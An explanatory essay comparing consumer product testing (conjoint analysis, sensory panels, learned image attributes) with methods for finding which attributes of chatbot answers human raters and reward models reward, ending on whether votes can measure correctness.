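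An orthogonal design keeps attributes uncorrelated only in the descriptions or samples that people judge. A real phone with a larger battery is usually heavier, and a drink with less sugar is thinner and lower in calories. A designer changing one attribute may have to accept changes in others.

### Sugar content and perceived sweetness

Sugar content is a property of a drink that a technician can measure with an instrument. Sweetness is how the drink tastes, and it need not rise in proportion to the sugar. Under Moskowitz's power function, an exponent of 1.3 would mean that doubling the sugar makes a drink taste about two and a half times as sweet. He also found, with puddings and drinks, that the relation changes from one food to another, so a company that knows only the best sugar content for its cherry drink can't use that number for a pudding.

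To measure sweetness itself, a company usually relies on a trained descriptive panel. This gives it the level without asking consumers, but it still depends on people, who must first agree on what to measure. Berget, Bech and colleagues (2021) describe a similar gap in audio in *Sound quality perception of loudspeakers evaluated by different sensory descriptive methods*. Engineers have long had international standards for measuring the physical properties of sound, such as frequency response, but methods for measuring what listeners hear lagged behind. Audio researchers eventually drew on the panels and preference maps of food science.

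Berget and colleagues combined several tests of the same five loudspeakers, each playing the same five pieces of music. A loudspeaker sounds different in different rooms. To give every listener the same item, the researchers recorded the loudspeakers with a dummy head in one standardized room and played the recordings over the same headphone system at each test site. Some tests used a static version of this system and others a dynamic version, but the researchers judged the difference to be minor.

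Fourteen trained assessors picked words from the Sound Wheel, a standard vocabulary for describing sound, and settled on six attributes: attack, bass depth, brilliance, dark/bright, presence and width. Another test started from the same vocabulary but used untrained listeners. Nine of them tried out 28 terms, and the researchers kept the 22 that the listeners understood and found useful for telling the loudspeakers apart. Those 22 terms covered only three of the trained panel's six attributes. In both tests the list was set before the main ratings began, but the loudspeakers alone did not determine what was on it.

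Berget and colleagues also cite a warning from earlier work that trained assessors and consumers may perceive products differently. A panel can therefore measure an attribute consistently even if consumers pay little attention to it.

### Attributes that consumers supply

Some methods start without a list of attributes. In free-choice profiling, which dates from 1984, each person describes the products in their own words and scores them on their own scales. One person might score colas for "sharp" and "heavy", and another for "sour", "syrupy" and "flat". The analyst then has to combine each person's table of scores with the others, even though the columns have different meanings.

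A common method for this is generalized Procrustes analysis. Write $X_i$ for person $i$'s table, with one row per product, and add columns of zeros where needed so that all the tables have the same width. The analyst looks for a stretch $s_i$, a rotation $R_i$ and a shift $T_i$ for each table that bring all of them as close as possible to a shared average $Z$:

$$\min \sum_i \big\| s_i X_i R_i + T_i - Z \big\|^2$$

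A further constraint keeps the tables from all shrinking to a point. If the colas one person calls "sharp" are the ones another calls "sour", the procedure lines up the two words without anyone deciding that they mean the same thing. It can do this without a fixed list of attributes because everyone tasted the same fixed set of colas.

The psychologist George Kelly devised the repertory grid in the 1950s to study how people see those around them. It draws out attributes through comparisons. An interviewer presents three items and asks how two of them are alike and different from the third. Someone looking at three phones might say that two look serious and one looks like a toy. That person then rates all the phones on a scale from serious to toylike, and further sets of three produce more scales.

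In a similar task in the loudspeaker study, listeners arranged the loudspeakers on a screen, with similar ones close together, and then described them in their own words. Arrangements by 11 trained listeners led to preference maps comparable to those from the full descriptive panel, though slightly less accurate. The maps based on arrangements by 51 consumers were less comparable. The attributes consumers come up with themselves may therefore be noisier, but the consumers could also have differed from the trained panel because they were listening for different things.

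Companies can use attributes found this way in later tests. A conjoint researcher who starts with a fixed list of attributes may have gotten it from earlier interviews or from an expert. In *Your Reviews Replicate You* (2026), a conjoint study of computer monitors that uses language models in place of customers, the researchers got their five attributes by consulting a product planning manager.

### Attributes learned from images

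The look of a car or a package has no ready-made list of attributes. Zhang and colleagues note that ordinary conjoint analysis can test explicit attributes such as size and color, but cannot learn preferences for implicit ones such as cuteness. Researchers can instead define visual attributes themselves. In *Visual Conjoint*, Orsborn, Cagan and Boatwright (2015) review 15 years of studies that describe a product's appearance mathematically, so that researchers can vary it like any other attribute.

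Burnap, Hauser and Timoshenko (2019), in *Design and Evaluation of Product Aesthetics*, argue that the look of a car can't be broken up in this way because the effect of each part depends on the others. In their view, people don't judge a new BMW by adding up the appeal of its headlights, hood slope and window height. Carmakers have traditionally tested designs by showing them to a few hundred consumers, at $100,000 to $1 million per test. Burnap and his coauthors instead trained a neural network to compress each image from 196,608 numbers to 512 and to predict consumers' ratings from those. In the 2019 version of the paper, later published as *Product Aesthetic Design* (2023), they used 7,000 rated images and 180,000 unrated ones, and the network's predictions were 38% better than a baseline. The researchers point out that none of the 512 numbers stands for an attribute a designer could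 name, such as "round headlight".

In *Generative Interpretable Visual Design*, Sisodia, Burnap and Kumar (2024) used pictures of 6,187 watches auctioned at Christie's to try to learn attributes that people could name. One neural network turned each picture into 20 numbers, and another tried to redraw the picture from them. Training rewarded accurate redrawing but penalized statistical dependence among the numbers. The researchers wanted each number to control a separate aspect of the watch, much as an orthogonal design varies storage independently of price.

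Pictures alone can't determine which aspect of a watch each number should track. If one number tracks dial color and another tracks strap color, two numbers that each mix both colors could describe the same pictures equally well. Sisodia and colleagues therefore also trained the numbers to predict each watch's brand, period and type of movement, taken from the auction records. This made repeated training runs agree more closely on the attributes, with a score of 0.398 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.131 for pictures alone.

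Only six of the 20 numbers visibly changed the watch. The researchers looked at what each one changed and named them dial color, dial size, dial shape, strap color, rim color and knob size. They then asked 99 people which part of the watch was changing. Their table shows agreement between 70% and 88% for the six attributes, with an average of 80%, although their text gives the average as 86%.

The second network can draw a watch for any setting of the six numbers, so the researchers could run a conjoint study on appearance. They generated a watch for each of the 729 combinations of three levels per attribute, and 253 people chose between pairs. An additive model with separate part-worths for each person predicted 71.6% of the choices held back for testing, and a version that allowed attributes to interact predicted 70.7%.

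This result seems to count against the view that people judge looks only as a whole. But the interaction model had trouble converging, and the generated watches differed only along the six learned attributes, not in subtler relationships between parts like those Burnap and colleagues describe in cars. The set of attributes also depended on which auction facts the analysts chose to use in training.

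Learned attributes can also depend on consumers' behavior. *A Deep Learning Approach to Heterogeneous Consumer Aesthetics in Fast Fashion* (2024) describes each garment by 64 numbers, which the researchers tuned on purchase records. They note that where products differ mainly in looks, the attributes that matter most are hard to measure. Past purchases helped define the garments' attributes, whereas a company could compute the level of a watch's attribute from its picture without knowing what anyone liked.

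### How strong the contrast with AI answers can be

Whether a product's attributes are fixed and measurable therefore depends on the product and on the attribute.

| | Same item for everyone | List exists beforehand | Level known without consumers | One attribute can change alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sugar in a soft drink | Yes | Yes | Yes, from the recipe | Nearly |
| Storage in a conjoint study | Yes | Yes | Yes, from the description | Yes, on paper |
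| Sound of a loudspeaker | With careful playback | Once listeners agree on terms | Yes, from a trained panel | Difficult |
| Look of a watch | Yes | No | Yes, from a trained network | Partly, in generated images |

AI answers differ from everything in the table because a chatbot writes each answer for one prompt. A developer can show the same answer to fifty raters, but later users will ask other questions and receive other answers. A drinks company can sell the same cola it tested because cola is mass-produced, but not every product is. A barber also gives each customer a different haircut, so last week's customers can't rate the next one.

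For the other three meanings, the contrast between products and answers is strong for attributes like sugar or storage. It is much weaker for the look of a car, where researchers learn attributes from images much as AI researchers learn them from text. A critic who says that products have known attributes and answers don't is comparing answers with the products that are easiest to describe.

Researchers can vary the attributes of a text deliberately. Brauner's software can have a language model write a short description of each product in a conjoint study, and researchers can use some of the attributes to control the style of the writing. But an instruction to write more warmly may also make the text longer. The design table would record only the change in warmth, so the researcher would have to check the finished texts for differences in length and anything else that might affect people's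 choices.

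## How the attributes of an AI answer are learned

A developer who wants to know why people chose one chatbot answer over another starts with two texts and a choice. The texts don't come with a recipe or a table of attribute levels, so the developer has to infer the attributes. One way is to list attributes and have people or a language model score each answer on them. Another is to run an algorithm that searches the answers for consistent differences, then name those differences. A third is to train a reward model on the choices, which leaves the attributes unnamed inside the model.

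### Scoring answers against a list

Scoring answers on a list of attributes comes closest to the work of a descriptive panel. For the dataset *HelpSteer* (2023), Wang and colleagues had annotators score each answer on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A sensory scientist would accept only some of these. Verbosity would qualify because it describes an answer much as saltiness describes a crisp, but helpfulness is close to an overall verdict, which a descriptive panel never gives. A model that predicts people's choices from helpfulness scores is therefore partly predicting one overall judgment from another.

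Go, Korbak and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs*, use a language model as the panel. They prompt it to score each answer on a list of features, then fit a logistic regression that predicts people's choices from the scores. The fitted weights work like part-worths. In an invented example, a point of factual accuracy is worth 0.6 and a point of readability 0.2. An answer that scores 8 for accuracy and 5 for readability then leads a rival that scores 6 and 9 by 0.6 × 2 − 0.2 × 4 = 0.4, which gives it about a 60% chance of being chosen.

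This approach assumes that the list contains what matters to people. An attribute missing from the list can't get a weight, and its effect shows up in the weights of whichever listed attributes tend to accompany it. The approach also assumes that the scorer and the people choosing mean the same thing by a word like "coherent".

*PrefPalette* (Li, Sclar and colleagues, 2025) also starts from a list of attributes, but trains a small model to recognize each one. Nine of the 19 attributes concern manner, such as formality, humor and empathy. The other ten are basic human values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, such as security and tradition. For formality, a much larger model rewrites a text at several levels of formality, and the small model learns to score the more formal version higher. The training loss is the Bradley–Terry loss used for reward models, applied to one attribute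 at a time. A final model then combines the 19 predictors, with weights that depend on the text and its setting.

The system in this study predicted which of two Reddit comments had received more net votes. Averaged over 45 Reddit communities, it was right 84.9% of the time, compared with 83.7% for a version without attributes. GPT-4o, which Li and colleagues prompted instead of training on the votes, was right 57.9% of the time. The paper's abstract reports this difference of 27 percentage points as a 46.6% gain, which is relative to GPT-4o's accuracy.

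The named attributes account for little of this. When the final model received only the 19 scores, its accuracy was 84.0%, within the noise of the version without attributes. Accuracy rose further only when it received the predictors' internal vectors, which may carry information about a text beyond the attribute each predictor was trained to recognize. The learned weights look sensible. Verbosity counts for a lot in a forum where historians answer questions, and sarcasm counts in a forum for stories of malicious compliance. But Li and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.12 between verbosity and votes in the historians' forum.

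### Finding attributes in the data

Researchers who start from a list of attributes can test only those that the list's author thought of. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) instead look for the attributes in the answers themselves, much as Sisodia and colleagues did with pictures of watches. They applied their method to seven datasets of human choices.

Movva and colleagues first represent each answer as an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model assigns to a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Each embedding here has 1,536 numbers. For each pair of answers, they subtract one embedding from the other. If both answers are about the same trip to Rome, the subtraction largely removes that shared topic, and what remains reflects how the answers differ.

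These 1,536 differences mean nothing to a reader, so the researchers train a sparse autoencoder on them. This is a small neural network that has to describe each input with a few numbers and then reconstruct the input from that description. Write $e(y)$ for the embedding of answer $y$. Apart from a constant, the reconstruction has the form

$$e(y_1)-e(y_2) \approx \sum_{j=1}^{32} z_j\,d_j$$

Each $d_j$ is a direction that the autoencoder learns once for the whole dataset, and $z_j$ measures how much the two answers in a pair differ along it. Training keeps only the largest values and sets the rest to zero, so on average about four of the 32 are nonzero for each pair. The sign shows which answer has more of the feature. If feature 7 turns out to track bulleted lists, a positive $z_7$ means that the first answer has more of them, a negative value means that the second does, and zero means that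 the answers don't differ in their use of lists.

So far the features have only numbers. To name one, the researchers show GPT-5 five pairs with large values of $z_j$ and ask what most clearly distinguishes the two answers in each pair. They repeat this with different samples to get five candidate descriptions, such as "uses emojis".

The descriptions could be wrong, so each one has to pass a fidelity check. A smaller language model compares the two answers in each of 300 new pairs with the description and marks +1 if the first fits better, −1 if the second does and 0 if neither does. The fidelity score is the correlation between these marks and $z_j$. Movva and colleagues keep the highest-scoring candidate description for each feature and discard the feature if that correlation is not statistically significant. On average, 19.6 of the 32 features remained. The mean fidelity was 0.33, and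 a description with that score accounts for about 11% of the variation in its feature. Movva and colleagues therefore advise treating a description as a starting point and reading examples before relying on it.

When the researchers replaced the autoencoder's features with principal components, which are also used in preference mapping, only 4.9 of the 32 passed the check. A sensory scientist can interpret a principal component because it combines attributes that a panel has already named, but the numbers in an embedding have no names.

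The last step uses people's choices for the first time. For each surviving feature, a logistic regression estimates how the feature relates to winning while controlling for length:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma\,\ell)$$

Here $\ell$ is the difference in word count between the two answers. The researchers convert $\beta_j$, the quantity of interest, into a change in the predicted win rate. On the public leaderboard LMArena, headings, lists and bold type raised an answer's predicted win rate by 19 percentage points compared with an answer of the same length without them.

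Some raters had explained their choices in writing, which let the researchers check the features independently. According to a language model, 60.4% of the explanations matched at least one feature active for that pair, while 33.3% matched at least one of four random inactive features. The second figure is high because several features, such as giving concrete suggestions, are broad enough to fit many explanations.

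Another method of discovery skips the embeddings. In *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2025), Findeis and colleagues show a language model pairs of answers, tell it which answer won, and ask it to propose principles that would explain the choice. They then group similar principles and test which ones predict the data. Movva and colleagues compared this prompting method with their own on five datasets, taking the top ten features from each method on each dataset. Of the 50 features from each method, 43 of theirs were statistically significant predictors, compared with 28 from the prompting method. These counts come from the developers of one of the two methods. The prompting method tended to produce broad principles, such as answering with clarity and creativity, and it missed the preference for headings and lists on LMArena. But when both sets of features were put into the same regression, 21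 of the prompting method's features remained significant, so each method found things that the other had missed.

Movva and colleagues removed prompts with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding questions, before applying their method. (Their appendix describes the filter in reverse, presumably by mistake.) They reasoned that correctness might dominate people's choices on such prompts and that embeddings are unlikely to encode it. Two solutions to an equation that differ only in a sign have nearly the same embedding, so the method has almost no chance of detecting the difference. The attributes it lists therefore apply to questions on which opinions can reasonably differ.

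### A dataset's answers limit what it can measure

A company can't learn how people feel about salt from ten equally salty crisps. Movva and colleagues make the same point about AI answers, where raters can express a preference only about differences that the answers contain. They use "measurable preferences" for the ways in which a dataset's paired answers differ, and "expressed preferences" for the differences associated with an answer being chosen.

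PRISM and Community Alignment, a 2025 dataset, gave people the same instruction to start conversations about their values. The answers in PRISM came from 21 models and differ mostly in tone, style and whether the model engages with the question. In Community Alignment, a single model wrote all four answers to each prompt and was instructed to express diverse values. Those answers are similar in style but differ in substance, for example in whether they recommend luxury or budget travel. Someone who cares about thrift would have had more chances to show it in Community Alignment than in PRISM.

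Unlike conjoint researchers, developers who collect comparisons usually get whatever variation their models produce. The autoencoder and the descriptions don't use the choices, so a developer could run those steps to find out what a set of answers can measure before paying anyone to judge them.

The same attribute can also help in one dataset and hurt in another. On LMArena, refusing a request lowered the predicted win rate by 31 points, the largest effect there. In HH-RLHF, a set of comparisons published by Anthropic in 2022, complying with a violent or illegal request rather than refusing lowered the win rate by 14 points. Slang and colloquial language raised the win rate by 7 points on Reddit, and an informal tone also helped on LMArena, but in PRISM informality had the largest negative effect of all the attributes compared.

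These reversals could come from how each dataset's autoencoder divided up the differences. The researchers ruled this out for informality by having one language model apply the same description to 10,000 pairs from every dataset. At least two explanations remain. The raters may have different tastes, or people may like jokes in casual chat but dislike them in a conversation about abortion, as they might like salt in crisps but not in yogurt. The comparison can't separate these explanations because both the prompts and the raters change from one dataset to the next. A developer who pools the datasets, as is common, trains on choices that partly cancel out.

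### Leaving the attributes unnamed

A reward model can learn attributes without being given a list or descriptions of them. Anything it uses to tell good answers from bad ones is a learned attribute in the loosest sense, like the 512 numbers Burnap and colleagues used to predict how people would rate a car's looks.

The advantage is accuracy. Movva and colleagues compared their features with a reward model using a measure called AUC. Take one pair in which the first answer won and another in which it lost. The AUC is the probability that the model gave the first answer a higher chance of winning in the former pair than in the latter, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. Averaged over five datasets, the features scored 0.672 and a reward model trained on the same choices scored 0.766. The results for each dataset vary a good deal:

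| Dataset | Discovered features | Reward model | Share of the reward model's gain over guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 0.700 | 0.716 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.769 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.833 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.789 | 30% |

On LMArena, a few nameable differences per pair predict choices almost as well as a reward model does, but on HH-RLHF most of what the reward model uses has not yet been identified. Part of the reason may be that the features describe only the answers, not the prompt. Adding information about how the prompt and answer relate raised the AUC of an embedding-based predictor on HH-RLHF from 0.647 to 0.674, a larger gain than the average across datasets, but most of the gap with the reward model remains.

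A developer has to assume that whatever distinguished winning answers in the training data will mean the same thing in new answers. Community Alignment shows how this assumption can fail. Mentioning environmental sustainability lowered an answer's predicted win rate by 34 points. The answer pairs suggest that raters were objecting to irrelevance, because people had asked for things like outfit ideas for a formal event and one of the answers lectured them about renting clothes. Hostility to the environment is an unlikely explanation, since three quarters of the raters placed themselves in the political center or on the left. A reward model trained on these choices might learn to penalize irrelevance, or it might learn to penalize sustainability and carry that over to a question about home insulation. Its accuracy on similar data would look much the same either way.

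Named features can help a developer find and correct such problems. On LMArena, the refusal feature was most active in pairs where one answer properly refused a toxic request and the other complied, and voters overwhelmingly chose the one that complied. Movva and colleagues reversed the recorded choice in the 1,000 pairs where this feature was strongest and retrained a reward model. Its accuracy on a safety test, where guessing would score 25%, rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, with no significant loss on other tests. The researchers made this correction without naming the attributes inside the reward model.

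### What people ask for and what they reward

A more direct way to learn which attributes matter is to ask people. PRISM participants rated the importance of several attributes before they talked to any chatbot, so researchers can compare what people ask for with what they reward. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzes 29,347 answers rated by 1,396 of these participants. Up to four models answered each opening prompt, and the paper compares answers only within a conversation, so differences between people or questions could not distort the results.

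Answer length, which the survey had not asked about, was the strongest predictor of ratings. An answer one standard deviation longer than the others got 5.56 more points on a 100-point scale, after adjustments for which model wrote it, its position on the screen and 11 other measured features. Lists and headings predicted ratings 1.93 points higher, and phrases typical of refusals or AI disclaimers predicted ratings 2.14 points lower. In later turns, where participants compared two answers from the same model, length predicted a 1.84-point increase. The two figures for length are not strictly comparable because they come from different stages of the conversation.

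The researchers also built a text measure for each of the seven attributes in the survey, and then checked the measures against what people said they had perceived. After choosing an answer, participants had rated how factual, safe or helpful it was. For five of the seven attributes, the link between the text measure and the matching perception, where 0 is no association, was as follows:

| Attribute in the survey | Text measure | Link with people's perception |
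|---|---|---|
| Well written and coherent | Absence of defects such as cut-off text | 0.09 |
| Multiple viewpoints | Phrases that introduce viewpoints | 0.08 |
| Factual and informative | Numbers and capitalized words per 100 words | 0.01 |
| Helpful and relevant | Similarity of the answer to the prompt | 0.01 |
| Safe | Phrases that express caution | −0.01 |

Longer answers seemed more factual to people (0.09), whereas answers dense with names and numbers hardly did.

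Chen and colleagues then tested whether people who said they cared more about an attribute also rewarded it more. They found no such link with the text measures. For instance, people who cared relatively more about factual answers did not reliably give higher ratings to answers full of names and numbers. In a statistical model that compared several ways of measuring the same attributes, the average extra reward for the text measures was 0.00 points. The researchers also measured how factual, creative or safe other participants had found each language model's answers. By this measure, stated priorities did match ratings, with an average extra reward of 0.85 points.

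This resembles the difference between sugar and sweetness. A shopper who asks for a less sweet yogurt is talking about a taste, and an analyst with only a poor measure of sugar content might wrongly conclude that the request had nothing to do with what the shopper buys. The analogy is imperfect because the perceived attributes describe each of the 21 models as a whole, not the particular answer a person rated. Models that people found factual also tended to be the ones they found helpful and creative, so the result might reflect only general quality. Chen and colleagues removed the shared part of the seven perceptions and still found an average extra reward of 0.29 points. When they deliberately matched each priority with the wrong attribute, the effect disappeared.

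Participants' requests in earlier conversations predicted how much weight they gave length when they rated later answers, but their relative priorities among the seven attributes in the survey did not. Those who had asked for shorter answers gave length less weight, and those who had asked for more detail gave it more. A developer who wants to know how long an answer should be would therefore do better to ask about length than about helpfulness.

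People also differed in how they weighted the same attribute, which is relevant to whether they fall into groups with different tastes in AI answers. In Community Alignment, Movva and colleagues found that raters disagreed most about paragraphs versus bulleted lists. Most preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. In PRISM, the average weight on length was 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between people, adjusted for how widely each person spreads their ratings. If those weights follow a normal distribution, roughly 9% of people would give longer answers lower ratings.

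Those people are much harder to identify. With a median of six conversations per person, estimates of a person's length weight from two halves of their conversations were almost unrelated. The best source of personal information raised accuracy in predicting new choices by 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of everyone's pooled ratings raised it by 1.11. This fits the small gains from personal tuning in PRISM-X.

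### Why one attribute can hardly change alone

The extra words in a longer answer may be facts, examples, caveats or repetition, and each of these could affect the rating. The figure of 5.56 points for length therefore does not mean that adding words to an answer would raise its rating by that much. Similarly, an answer with more headings usually has more content under them.

An invented example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose being long adds 1 point to an answer's score and containing useful extra facts adds 2. In the dataset, 80% of long answers contain those facts, compared with 20% of short ones.

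| Answers | Points for length | Average points for facts | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 1 | 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 | 2.6 |
| Short | 0 | 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 | 0.4 |

An analyst who compares the averages concludes that length adds 2.2 points, more than twice its true effect, because 1.2 of those points are due to the facts. An orthogonal design would prevent this error by making the facts equally common in long and short answers, but comparisons between chatbot answers rarely come from such a design.

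An analyst who knows which answers contain the facts can easily fix the problem by comparing long and short answers within each group. Among answers with the facts, long ones score 3 and short ones score 2. Among answers without them, long ones score 1 and short ones score 0. The difference is 1 point in both groups, which is the true effect of length. But this correction depends on measuring accurately whether each answer contains the facts. If the analyst uses a detector that is right about any given answer three times in four, comparing long and short answers with the same detector result reduces the estimated effect of length only from 2.2 to about 2.0.

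Chen and colleagues adjust for informational density, but that measure had almost no link with how factual people found an answer. Some of the 5.56 points could therefore be a reward for content that the text measures missed. For this reason, they describe their results as associations. Movva and colleagues also describe theirs as associations. Their regressions control for length but not for the other features, so the 19 points for headings and lists could be partly due to the clearer organization that tends to come with them. They add that a reward model can learn a feature that merely accompanies what people like.

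### Rewriting an answer and rewriting it back

A drinks company can test whether sweetness affects people's preferences by making a second batch with less sugar. The nearest equivalent for text is to have a language model rewrite an answer, changing only one attribute, and then compare the scores of the two versions. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) used this approach in *RATE* to find out which attributes affect a reward model's scores. They found that the rewriting model changes more than it should. For example, GPT-4o nearly always corrects typos, whatever it has been asked to do.

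Their remedy is to rewrite the answer a second time, back to where it started, and to ignore the original. Suppose an answer $y$ lacks the attribute. Write $\mathrm{Re}(y,1)$ for a rewrite that adds the attribute and $\mathrm{Re}(y,0)$ for one that removes it. The estimated effect for this answer is

$$r\big(x,\mathrm{Re}(y,1)\big) - r\big(x,\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,1),0)\big)$$

If an answer already has the attribute, the first rewrite removes it and the second restores it. The overall estimate is the average over all the answers. Both texts in each comparison have passed through the rewriting model, so both have had their typos corrected, and the correction cancels out.

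Reber and colleagues tested this on film reviews with an attribute that should not matter, whether the review begins with a vowel. They added typos only to the reviews that began with a vowel. One of these scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant and also fixed the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing these two texts suggests that beginning with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points. When GPT-4o rewrote the review again to begin with a vowel, the score stayed at −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites correctly gives an effect of zero. Across all the reviews, the estimates from simple averages and from single rewrites got worse as the researchers added more typos, while the estimate from double rewrites stayed close to zero.

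Reber and colleagues then applied the method to several of the best-performing reward models on a public benchmark. Simple averages gave much larger effects for length, complexity and helpfulness than double rewriting did. They suggest that the well-known bias of reward models toward long answers may be mainly an artifact of measuring it by simple averages. One of the models had been built to correct several biases in another, including the bias toward length. They estimate that it improved less than it seemed to, and that it may have started to penalize complexity.

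The proof that double rewriting gives the right answer on average rests on two assumptions, and both may not hold for length. One is that the unwanted changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. Typo correction meets this condition, since GPT-4o fixes typos whether it is lengthening or shortening a text, but changes to facts may not. In the example above, a short answer without the extra facts scores 0. If the rewriting model lengthens it by adding them, the longer version scores 3. If the model then shortens that version by cutting the facts, the score returns to 0. The estimated effect of length is therefore 3 points, which is further from the true value of 1 than the estimate from simply comparing averages.

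Whether that counts as an error depends on what the researcher means by length. Adding new facts and adding repetition both make an answer longer, but they are different changes. Reber and colleagues note that the instruction to the rewriting model in effect defines the attribute, and they recommend revising the instruction after reading the results. If the instruction is to lengthen an answer without adding information, the researcher would be measuring the effect of padding. The researcher still has to judge whether the model followed the instruction, because there is no correct rewrite to compare with.

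The other assumption is that the unwanted changes add the same amount to the score regardless of the attribute under study. Suppose GPT-4o adds headings to everything it rewrites, and extra length is worth 2 points in an answer with headings but 1 point in one without. Both rewrites have headings, so the method gives an estimate of 2 points even if none of the original answers had headings. The study of four phones relied on a similar assumption.

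PrefPalette also trains its attribute predictors on rewrites, which Li and colleagues assume differ only in the intended attribute. A language model writes both versions in each training pair, so a side effect common to all the rewrites cancels out here too. But if the more formal version of a comment also tends to be longer, the formality predictor will learn to respond partly to length.

Double rewriting is cheap enough for routine use. Reber and colleagues paid about $60 to rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice. However, they measured the response of reward models, and length could have a small effect on a reward model's score but a large effect on people, or the reverse. A researcher could instead show the two rewrites to human raters, whose choices would be more direct evidence of what people reward than the associations in PRISM. A language model would already have tidied up these texts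 twice, so the result might not hold for the rougher answers that people actually receive.

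## Liking an answer and judging it correct

A rater may pick one chatbot answer over another because they enjoyed it more, or because they believe it is true and the other is false. The second premise of the argument for treating answers like products is that the thing to predict is what people like. This suits choices based on enjoyment, since someone who sincerely says they like a crisp can't be wrong about that. But a rater can be wrong about which answer is true, and both kinds of choice look the same in the training data.

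### What would show a judgment mistaken

A taste judgment is a report of what a person likes, and the standard for it is that person's sincere reaction. If someone likes a salty crisp and learns that everyone else hates it, they have no reason to think they were wrong about liking it. A correctness judgment is that an answer is true or solves the task, and it can be mistaken however sure the person feels. For example, a person who is sure that Lima is the capital of Chile is wrong, and anyone can check this on a map.

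Philosophers have studied this contrast through disagreements. *Faultless Disagreement* (Kölbel, 2003) defines a faultless disagreement as a case where one person believes a claim, another believes its negation, and neither has made a mistake. If one person correctly believes that a room has 25 chairs, nobody else can correctly believe that it doesn't. But a teacher who dislikes chocolate ice cream will usually let a child who is learning to talk call it delicious.

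A short proof seems to rule out faultless disagreement. Suppose Ann believes that sardines are tasty and Ben believes that they aren't. If sardines are tasty, Ben believes something untrue, and if they aren't, Ann does. Believing something untrue is a mistake, so one of them is mistaken, and the same reasoning works for any claim. Kölbel avoids this conclusion by counting a belief as a mistake only if it is untrue from the believer's own perspective, and perspectives can differ about sardines but not about chairs.

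Iacona, in *Faultless or Disagreement*, accepts the proof and argues that a dispute can be faultless or a disagreement but never both. In his example, two wine connoisseurs taste an equally priced Barolo and Barbaresco. Each calls a different one better, and they soon drop the subject because each is only stating a preference. Then a friend claims that his very cheap boxed wine is as good as the Barolo. The connoisseurs argue with him because they think anyone with enough experience of wine would agree with them. "This is better" can therefore report a preference or make a claim that someone else could show to be false. Iacona adds that speakers sometimes have nothing definite in mind.

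Raters asked to choose "the better answer" face the same ambiguity. One may take it to mean the answer they enjoyed more, and another the answer that anyone who knew the subject would pick. Developers can see this problem without settling the philosophical dispute. Both philosophers accept that on some topics, when two people disagree, at least one must be wrong. In *Context and disagreement*, a survey of the debate, Stojanovic (2017) finds that disagreement gives no strong reason to adopt a new theory of meaning.

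Taste judgments can also go wrong. Kölbel imagines a man who thinks Grace Kelly was prettier than Mai Zetterling, another film actress, only because he has forgotten what Zetterling looked like. A taste test mostly avoids this kind of mistake because the taster judges the crisp while eating it. The taster's report settles what they like at that moment, though they may tire of the crisp by the end of the bag. A rater with two answers on the screen can report equally well which one they enjoyed more.

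### A poem, a dose, a summary and a refusal

Most answers can be judged both by how much people like them and by whether they are correct. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a study of why raters disagree, mentions a request for a refried bean recipe in the style of Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky". Readers may find one such poem more fun than another as a matter of taste, but taste doesn't determine whether a cook who followed the poem would end up with refried beans.

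People also argue about artistic merit as if there were a correct answer. *The Limits of Faultless Disagreement* (Baker, 2014) discusses two people who dispute whether Beethoven was a better composer than Mozart. Similarly, a rater who has read a lot of poetry and picks the first of two poems might be claiming that any practiced reader would prefer it. The developer then has to choose, as a winemaker might, between predicting what ordinary readers enjoy and predicting what practiced readers recommend.

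If a parent asks how much of a painkiller to give a child, the dose in the answer is either safe or not. The parent may also report finding one answer more reassuring than another, and that report would be true even if the reassuring answer gave a dangerous dose.

Rating a summary involves more than taste. The summary is correct only if it matches the original article, and a rater who hasn't read the article can't judge that. What it should include depends on what the reader needs it for. An investor reading about a drug trial might be delighted with a short, lively summary that leaves out the trial's failure, but it wouldn't have told them what they needed to know. If a summary is correct and includes what the reader needs, its length and tone are matters of taste.

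Whether a tactful refusal is the better answer isn't simply a matter of taste or factual correctness. One prompt in the study by Zhang and colleagues asks for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One answer refuses and the other offers some. Raters might like the refusal's gentle wording, and they might hold true or false beliefs about how physical discipline affects animals. But two raters who agree on both points could still disagree about whether a company's chatbot should answer, because neither liking nor factual knowledge alone settles what the chatbot ought to do.

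### Why votes do not measure correctness

The argument against counting votes on factual questions has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A sincere report of liking settles what the taster likes.
2. A choice between two answers often rests on a belief about which one is true or works.
3. Many people can hold the same false belief at once.
4. Therefore, the share of people who choose an answer does not measure whether it is correct.

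The first premise explains why counting reports is a good way to measure taste. Each sincere report is a fact about what someone likes, so a company that counts enough reports from the right people learns what it wanted to know.

In earlier work cited by Zhang and colleagues, people's judgments of whether an answer was correct agreed almost perfectly with their judgments of its overall quality. This is some evidence for the second premise, since beliefs about truth may weigh heavily in people's choices. But people could also be calling an answer correct because they like it. Their judgments would then be poor evidence of correctness, which would weaken the case for counting votes.

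The third premise doesn't require the raters to be careless. They may lack the same piece of knowledge, or find the same confident sentence convincing. Here is an invented example in which 100 raters compare a dry answer that is correct with a fluent answer that contains an error:

| Raters | Choose the dry correct answer | Choose the fluent wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 30 who spot the error | 30 | 0 |
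| 70 who do not | 14 | 56 |
| All 100 | 44 | 56 |

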